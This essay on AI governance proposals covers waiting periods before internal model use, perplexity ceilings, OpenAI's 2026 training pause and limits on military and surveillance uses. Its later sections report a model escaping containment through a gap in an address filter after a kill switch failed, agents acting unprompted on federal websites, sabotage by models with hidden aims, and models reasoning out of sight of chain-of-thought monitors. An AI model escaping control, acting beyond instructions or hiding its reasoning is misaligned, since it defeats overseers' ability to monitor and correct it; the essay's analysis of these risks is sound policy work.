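Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project simulates it as a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces AI that speeds up the research further. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes two of the simulation's assumptions. The first is that computing power follows a fixed forecast, however fast the research goes. The second is that AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments are worth running, improves by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace. Among human researchers, that would be about the gap between the average and the best in 700. The project's median forecast for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work was July 2027.

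In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added Amodei's rule to this simulation. Research continues during each wait with the best model already in use. They found that a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37.

The delay is longer than the wait because the rule applies again to each new model, but not much longer because the older model is only slightly behind. Suppose researchers would take 400 days to reach superintelligence if they always used the newest model, but work at 80 percent of that speed with models 60 days older. The research then takes 400 / 0.8 = 500 days, a delay of 100 days. If the older models were good enough to keep research at 95 percent of full speed, the delay would be only 21 days.

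Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants the companies to stop, does a rougher calculation for Anthropic's 14-day rule in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that AI passes beyond human control after six more generations of models, and that all progress stops during each wait. That gives a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37. Much of the gap is probably because he doesn't count the research that the previous model can do during each wait, though the calculations also differ in other ways.

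Gould and Bostock's two results also show diminishing returns. Each day of a 14-day wait adds about 2.6 days of delay on average, while each day of a 60-day wait adds 2.1. This is because a longer wait slows progress more, so a model of a given age is not as far behind the newest. To gain even one of the extra years Amodei hopes for, companies would have to wait at least 365 / 2.1 = 174 days before using each model, and probably longer. An agency with the power to lengthen the wait could require that, but 174 days is about twice the longest initial wait Amodei suggests.

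### How much depends on the simulation

Lifland reports similar results for two earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays AI that fully automates AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait delays them by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. These figures agree with Gould and Bostock's, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modeling, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

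A much simpler calculation helps to show which assumptions matter. Suppose that AI's help makes research speed double at regular intervals, and that a rule then forces everyone to use models two months old. If speed would have doubled every month, it now doubles every two months. Under the rule, the newest model would support research twice as fast as the permitted one does, so the work goes at half the pace and each doubling takes twice as long. The same reasoning gives these results for slower takeoffs:

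| Doubling time without the rule (months) | Doubling time with a two-month wait | Delay after four doublings | Delay as a share of the original time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 4.18 | 4.7 | 39% |
| 6 | 7.26 | 5.0 | 21% |
| 12 | 13.32 | 5.3 | 11% |

The wait adds between 4 and 5.5 months, whether the four doublings would have taken four months or four years. The delay depends much more on the number of doublings, and eight would double it. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The last column partly supports the comparison, since the wait makes the fastest takeoff in the table last twice as long but hardly changes the length of the slowest.

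The date when AI can do nearly all white-collar work is far less certain than the delay from a 60-day wait. ronbodkin's variant of the simulation separates two kinds of research taste. One is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large one, which AI can practice because running the large experiment shows whether the prediction was right. The other is judging whether a good score reflects anything of real value, which is hard to measure and therefore hard to train. How fast the second kind improves is disputed. If it improves by half a standard deviation a year instead of three, the date moves from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is about five times the delay from the wait. If takeoff is that slow, the wait may still add several months, but they would matter less because people would already have more time to prepare.

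Researchers also disagree about how much of the recent acceleration AI caused. METR credits AI with 80 percent of the speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, and estimates that accounting for this cuts AI's share to less than half. In the formula Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. A waiting period reduces only the labor. If only labor fell to 80 percent in the example above, research would still run at 0.8^0.55 = 88 percent of full speed, and the delay would shrink from 100 days to about 52. The AI Futures simulation also includes compute, so its result depends on how much weight compute gets.

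The forecasters made generous assumptions about how the rule would work in practice. Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Congress seldom acts that fast, and if the project's July 2027 forecast is right, a law that took effect next summer would come too late to slow much of the takeoff.

A cap on research compute could also provide more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping the share of compute companies use to make AI more capable at 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The company in their example uses 64 percent for such research, so it would have to move about three quarters of that compute to something else. It could sell much of it to customers to recover part of the loss. elifland and romeo think such caps are as good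 as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has longer-term advantages. They think the two are close enough in value that campaigners should push for whichever is significantly more feasible.

### Testing a model before it does research

A waiting period may prevent harm even if it hardly delays superintelligence. A company that uses a new model for research lets it help build the next one, and a model with hidden aims might sabotage that work. A wait gives testers a chance to find such a problem first. If they do, the wait prevents all the harm the sabotage would have caused, and that could be worth far more than 126 days. If the model is safe, or hides its aims well enough, testing prevents no harm.

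annawang designed a version of the rule for this purpose. Whenever a company wanted to use a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, it would first send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the required number of days had passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The number might have to rise because more capable models can have faults that short tests miss, such as those that appear only in swarms, on long tasks, or when a model has a memory. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for instance if it could stop another model that was already causing damage.

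The company could continue training during the wait. annawang considered forbidding that too, but thought it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. A ban would also let better methods accumulate unused, so progress might jump once training resumed.

Another of Amodei's principles would let the government block the internal use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. Without this power, a company could start using the model internally after a 60-day wait even if the tests had gone badly. Lifland supports the power but expects officials to face contested judgment calls, because the science of assessing such risks is still poor.

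Safety researchers would also get a head start, because Amodei's rule lets them use the new model while capabilities researchers still have the old one. This could matter a good deal if AI helps safety work as much as it helps other research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that moves compute from its customers to safety research without delaying its other work. In the model, this lowers a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51 percent, and a 25 percent chance to 14 percent. Slowing capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point under the rules Gan tested. These results depend on assumptions about how well compute turns into safety, which nobody has measured, but they are a reason not to judge every proposal only by how many days of delay it causes.

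The rule has these benefits only if the company follows it, and outsiders cannot see which models its engineers use. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors would have to check how a company uses its computing power, because otherwise it could do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic are better placed than outsiders to notice a breach, since they have roughly the same access as employees.

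### Is a few months enough?

The AI Futures Project calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction and likes the waiting period, though it had already suggested a stronger one. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, as quoted by annawang, would let only models trained at least nine months ago assist AI research. The project also sees some value in the 14-day experiment as practice. But it thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. It would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the project would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

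Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disputes the belief about safety. He strongly agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause. But he thinks Amodei assumes, without arguing for it, that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with current systems, apart from the economic and social effects. But if the same methods cannot make superintelligence safe, four more months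 of them will not help much.

Amodei also hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's practices, a process he calls a race to the top. Job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. Mowshowitz likes this effect but regards Anthropic's standard as "woefully inadequate". He also notes that by staying at the front, the company pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster. Amodei acknowledges that tension.

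Häggström's main complaint is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic with hypothetical odds. If AI development has an 80 percent chance of going well with Anthropic in front and 60 percent with somebody else, then Anthropic stopping alone makes disaster more likely. This is a reasonable argument against stopping, but Anthropic could have chosen a wait longer than 14 days without stopping. If Gould and Bostock's figures hold for one company acting alone, going from 14 days to 60 would set it back a further 89 days, about as long as the gap between the leading American companies. Anthropic has therefore adopted the shorter wait on its own and asks for a law to impose the longer one.

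The value of a few months' delay depends on when the danger arrives. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. On that timetable, 126 days would add between a third and two thirds to the time available. Cotra (2026) suspects in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that many people who worry less about extinction also expect human-level AI soon, but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. They would see less reason to accept a four-month delay.

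China limits how far the United States can extend the wait by itself. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of 126 days fits within that lead, but the extra year or two he wanted in September generally does not, unless China slows down too. He proposes talks with China and export controls to hold it back, but the AI Futures Project complains that he seems to expect very low risk from a domestic slowdown alone. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) is more hopeful. It calculates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and treats this as the real American advantage, rather than a few months of research. As AI takes over more of the research, extra compute can supply extra researchers, so the country with more compute could catch up after a delay. If Parrack is right, the United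 States could wait longer than Amodei has proposed and still catch up, provided that export controls keep its compute advantage from shrinking.

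## A ceiling on measured model intelligence

Amodei's waiting period would slow AI development without setting a point at which it must stop. On the same day, 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such points in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They ask frontier developers to agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to pass each agreed level only after showing adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggests measuring those levels with a score called perplexity.

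### An agreement with the number left blank

Altman and Brockman want a limit even on AI that shares human aims. Their reason is that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. According to Constantin, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and society would decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

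The proposal doesn't specify a number, an enforcer or a law, which is probably much of why it is easy to accept. In the model from the first section, the chance *q* that a limit binds depends on where the threshold is set, so a company that endorses the principle has not yet agreed to give up anything in particular. The leading company can imagine a threshold just beyond its next model, while a company that is behind can imagine one at the leader's current level, and they will discover that they disagree only when someone proposes a number.

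Downes is therefore right that the proposal doesn't yet limit anything. But it puts the burden of proof on developers, which would be demanding if the first threshold were close to the level of current models. The companies also have an occasion to choose a threshold, because they agreed to establish safety standards in a White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Altman's hope that perplexity can help them carry out the accord.

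### What perplexity measures

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. At each point, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The tester takes the probability *p* of the token that actually came next, calculates −ln *p*, and averages this over the text. The average is called the log-perplexity, or loss, and a lower value means better prediction.

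Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The three results are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is 1.03. If the model had given the last token a probability of 0.2, the average would have been 0.80. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would score zero.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks this simple score reflects a model's intelligence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. For example, a model that can follow a proof can predict its next line much more easily. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", though unlike an IQ score, it does not compare the model with people.

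OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code, which it kept out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists Pachocki's figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 since then. A model that scored about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

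These differences look small. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent at a score of 0.76. Nothing in those numbers indicates that the last step would bring new mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator who set a threshold of 0.70 would be guessing what a model with that score can do.

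Perplexity still has a clear advantage over training compute as a measure to limit. Better pretraining methods help a developer stay below a compute ceiling, but they also lower the loss, so a perplexity limit can still stop the improved model. The score would also be hard to fake, even for a model that recognizes tests, because pretraining rewards accurate prediction at every token.

### How a model can comply and still improve

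After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing well at tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. Perplexity measures the model before this stage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, therefore considers it a poor basis for a limit by itself, although he calls it an excellent research tool. He published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's.

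oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The last column shows what would have happened if developers had agreed in early 2024 never to go below a log-perplexity of 0.90:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

OpenAI could have stayed within this limit and still gained 22 points on the index. The limit would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise rose from 130 to 140 with almost the same loss. Mowshowitz notes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress users noticed in that time.

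A perplexity limit might still slow progress considerably. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capabilities rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. At that rate, two years of progress would take almost four. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to the leading companies, and treats this slowdown as the most a limit could achieve, because companies under a real limit would move money and researchers from pretraining to methods that were still unrestricted.

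Kaplan worries that this shift could make AI more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model can learn to get them by cheating. Pretraining also has a danger, which is directly relevant to OpenAI's first threshold. Companies monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing their reasoning down. Changes in a model's design can increase this ability further.

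If draganover is right, perplexity is a better guide to whether people can monitor a model than to how capable it is. A limit on perplexity would push companies toward models that reason at length in writing, which monitors can read. Whether that is safer than Kaplan fears depends on how accurately the writing reflects the model's reasoning.

### Scores that companies can move

Companies also can't compare their scores. Each measures loss on its own code, and they divide text into tokens differently, so a loss of 0.76 would not mean the same thing at OpenAI and at Anthropic. Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only how fast each company's curve falls. An independent tester could test every company's models on the same secret text and adjust for the different tokens, but it would need access to unreleased models.

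A limit would also give companies a reason to score badly. OpenAI's test consists of code, so a developer close to the limit could remove similar code from the pretraining data, which would raise the model's measured loss, and then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to program. Kaplan says companies can change the score by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test. He would track several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

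Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on OpenAI's test. Even a perfect predictor can't know which of two equally good names a programmer will choose for a variable, so every text has a minimum loss above zero. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the loss that any model could still remove if the test's minimum were 0.60, but only 13 percent if it were 0.30. Thresholds at equal intervals of loss could therefore mark very unequal steps in ability.

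### Thresholds that models reach before anyone agrees on them

Pachocki's figures alarmed some readers because the scores have begun falling so fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the 13 models in OpenAI's data for METR and finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

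Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace but takes less than five months at the new one. In that time developers would have to agree on a threshold, what counts as an adequate safeguard, and who checks. Governments talked for eight years before they signed the 1963 test ban. If talks on AI took even one year and the new pace continued, the score would fall from 0.76 to about 0.60, well past the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. Negotiators could avoid this by agreeing that nobody goes below the current best score until they have settled on the next threshold, but that rule would immediately bind the leading developer.

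The new pace may not last. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it succeeded, it could apply two years of accumulated research and much more computing power within a few months. On this reading, the steep fall comes from OpenAI catching up, and the pace should slow again. Anthropic's curve fits this reading fairly well because it kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat, and its acceleration in 2026 is less clear.

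Two broad capability indexes, from Epoch AI and METR, show no matching acceleration. In a research note described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that using them better can raise test results with little change in perplexity. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of test data. Mowshowitz doubts it is an artifact, but a few months of data from one company are too little to tell.

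A single burst of progress is nearly as troublesome for a treaty or an industry agreement as a lasting acceleration. A company that does two years of research in six months can pass several thresholds before anyone has tested the safeguards for any of them.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, a cautious company falls behind. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's decision in September to stop training and testing its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts this as the company's second halt in three months. The halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. In one case, they had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without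 being told to.

OpenAI's incident report links the pause to an internal research model's escape from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the model escaped on 20 September after finding a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses it can look up, and the kill switch then failed.

The company set no end date. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI develops. It is unclear how long the pause lasted. OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, according to overfeed.news, but may have trained it before the pause.

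This also makes it hard to judge the "real competitive cost" that OpenAI claims. A two-month halt would be a serious loss for a company whose closest rivals are only a few months behind, but a one-week halt would hardly matter. Statements from outsiders support OpenAI's account of the website incidents. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried to hack a Department of Education website, and both agencies said they had found no harm. None of these statements shows that any training stopped. To confirm that, an auditor would need records of what the company's chips were doing.

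The pause shows that OpenAI was willing to announce a halt without a shared rule. But OpenAI paused because of an escape that a perplexity threshold would not have predicted. The company also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough, and its November proposal would need to replace that arrangement.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2023

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, wrote that the world would probably need an international authority like the IAEA to oversee any project above a threshold of capability or compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released their models. The three also suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how much capability grows each year.

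As recently as June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) backed an international organization that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. The November proposal relies instead on agreement among developers. But it goes further than the 2023 essay, which called stopping superintelligence "unintuitively risky and difficult" and said it might take a global surveillance regime. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

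Inspectors were easier to propose in 2023, when OpenAI thought AI might exceed experts in most fields within ten years and wanted to leave the models of the time alone. A company that proposes inspectors now would be subjecting its next model to inspection. The yearly limit on growth has also become harder to accept. If developers had agreed in 2023 to let log-perplexity fall by no more than 0.022 a year, OpenAI could have complied through 2025 without changing its average pace. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the same rule would forbid about six sevenths of the improvement.

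## Limits on particular uses of AI

A use limit forbids one thing that people might do with an AI model but, unlike a perplexity threshold or a compute ceiling, doesn't restrict which models developers may build. Most of the resistance comes from whoever wanted the forbidden use, which in 2026 was often the American government.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary included a similar statement, according to Dawn. The agreement is one sentence long. It doesn't define control or give either country a way to verify the other's compliance.

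Neither the United States nor China gave up much by agreeing not to give AI control over nuclear weapons. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters nobody had feared either country was about to do so. The United States already had a policy of keeping a human "in the loop", which Liang (2024) describes in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. China gave up slightly more, because it had never made such a statement before, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

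American policy requires humans to be involved in informing a decision on nuclear use as well as in carrying it out. The joint sentence covers only the decision itself, so it would still allow AI to run the sensors that warn of an attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. If an AI in Petrov's place had passed on the report, a Soviet leader would still have decided whether to fire, but based on a false warning and with only a few minutes to think.

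Still, a promise that costs almost nothing can be worth making when the harm is this large. Suppose that AI control of launches would add one percentage point to the chance of an accidental nuclear war that kills 100 million people, and that the sentence makes such automation less likely by one chance in a thousand. It would then save 0.01 × 0.001 × 100 million = 1,000 lives on average. (The numbers are invented.)

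The promise to keep human approval of nuclear launches could become hard to keep if a government feared a surprise attack on its leaders. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to launch a retaliatory strike even if the leadership was dead. By most accounts, it left the final launch decision to officers in a bunker. A government that no longer trusted the officers to survive might want to automate that step, and its rivals could not see the change because it would alter only software.

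### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi went further in November 2026, at least verbally. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that "SI", the administration's name for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026).

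The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI covers far more than nuclear weapons, but Voice of America reported that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke's description in December, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

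How much this restricts either army depends on what counts as "involved" and "major". An officer who approves 100 targets in half an hour is involved in every decision, but with 18 seconds for each, has little choice except to trust the machine. Using a swarm of drones to defend a single airfield may not count as a major action. Both armies can probably read Bessent's words in a way that lets them keep all their programs, so it is hard to name anything either president gave up.

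### Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

Within a day of Bessent's interview, the United States helped block a firmer version of the same idea. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the blinding laser protocol, had spent the week in Geneva discussing weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. More than 100 states wanted a new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

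The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement. On 21 November, after an all-night session, the parties agreed on a mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. Bot Mutiny, which draws on the Guardian, attributes the collapse to Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also name the United States.

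The American positions in Shenzhen and Geneva are easier to reconcile than they look, because a spoken understanding carries less risk for the United States than a treaty with the same wording. Under a spoken understanding, each army decides for itself what "autonomous" means. A treaty would settle the meaning in advance, and other countries could accuse the United States of a breach.

The choice of definition would also determine how many existing weapons a treaty covers. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, defines them broadly as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Phalanx, a gun that American warships have carried since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles, can do this. So can Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives into enemy radars when they switch on. Several navies would refuse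 a ban that used this definition with no exemptions, because they would lose guns like Phalanx.

In 2018 China suggested a definition of autonomous weapons that almost no existing weapon would meet. The weapon would have to be lethal, operate without human involvement at any stage of its task, be impossible to stop once it had started, kill indiscriminately, and learn new functions in ways people did not expect. The Phalanx naval gun falls outside the definition because its crew can switch it off, and the Harpy drone does because it doesn't learn. Few generals would want a weapon that they could neither aim nor stop, so governments could ban it and give up nothing, but the ban would also prevent very little harm.

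In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict, and restricting the rest. Ships could keep their anti-missile guns. Armies that want autonomous drones to hunt soldiers would have to do without them, which may be a serious loss. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, but a drone that needs no link can carry on. Armies have no obvious substitute for such drones, although they had a fairly good one for blinding lasers.

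### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also write a use limit into a contract, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans".

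Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the court's opinion. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered it removed from the department's systems within 180 days.

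Anthropic lost almost nothing by keeping the two prohibitions while its customer tolerated them. The Pentagon had more to lose, even if it had no plan to do either of the things they ruled out. Suppose it saw a 10 percent chance of ever needing one of them, in a situation where having it would be worth $20 billion. The expected cost of accepting the limit would then be $2 billion, ten times the value of the contract. In a hypothetical case like this, a buyer could reasonably spend a lot to remove a limit that may never affect what it does.

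The Pentagon also objected to having a private company enforce the limit. "Mass surveillance" has no agreed definition. An agency that buys Americans' location records from a data broker and has Claude sort them might be acting lawfully but still breaching its contract, and Anthropic would have the first say on whether it was in breach. Supporters of the government can fairly argue that voters elect officials, not software suppliers, to decide how the military acts within the law. Anthropic's supporters can reply that a supplier may choose what it sells, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere.

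Hegseth went beyond buying from other companies, because the designation also bars defense contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor might find dropping them easier than proving which employees had used Claude on which project, so Anthropic could lose customers who never wanted Claude for the uses that Anthropic forbids.

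Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judge found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk, and accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of the danger.

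Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases.

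Anthropic kept these two limits in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause, saying that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. Refusing Hegseth risked the business of one large customer and its contractors, but Anthropic could still build frontier models. A company may keep a limit on use under pressure that would make it drop a limit on development, because the limit on use doesn't threaten its position against rivals.

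It is much less clear that anyone is safer. Hegseth's order covered all the Pentagon's AI contracts, so another company that accepts "any lawful use" can supply a model for the same purposes. The harm avoided, *h*, is then only the difference between what the military could do with Claude and what it can do with the next best model. If other suppliers also learn from the ruling not to ask for such terms, fewer of them could adopt the limit than would have without the dispute. But the public now knows what the Pentagon refused to rule out, and Congress could forbid it for every supplier.

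### The European Union's list of forbidden practices

A legislature can impose a use limit on all suppliers and all customers together. The EU did so in Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. The article originally listed eight practices:

| Forbidden practice | What stays allowed |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm | Ordinary lawful advertising |
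| Exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty with similar results | Systems unlikely to cause significant harm |
| Scoring people on their behavior and treating them badly in unrelated settings | Lawful assessments for one purpose, such as credit checks |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from a profile or personality alone | Helping a person assess facts already tied to a crime |
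| Building face databases by scraping the internet or camera footage indiscriminately | Targeted collection |
| Reading emotions at work or in schools | Medical and safety purposes |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labeling lawfully acquired data |
| Identifying people live in public places for the police | Looking for missing people and certain victims; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

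The practice in the last row has the longest list of exceptions, and it is also the one that a powerful group most wanted to keep. Police need a judge or an independent authority to approve each use, though in an emergency they can start first and request approval within 24 hours. The ban covers only live identification, so police can instead record a demonstration and search the footage the next day. A different part of the Act allows this under certain conditions.

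Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. What the article has stopped is still hard to know, because a company that drops a feature before launch leaves no public trace, and some of the practices were already illegal, though with smaller penalties. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 for building a database of scraped faces, months before the AI Act's ban applied.

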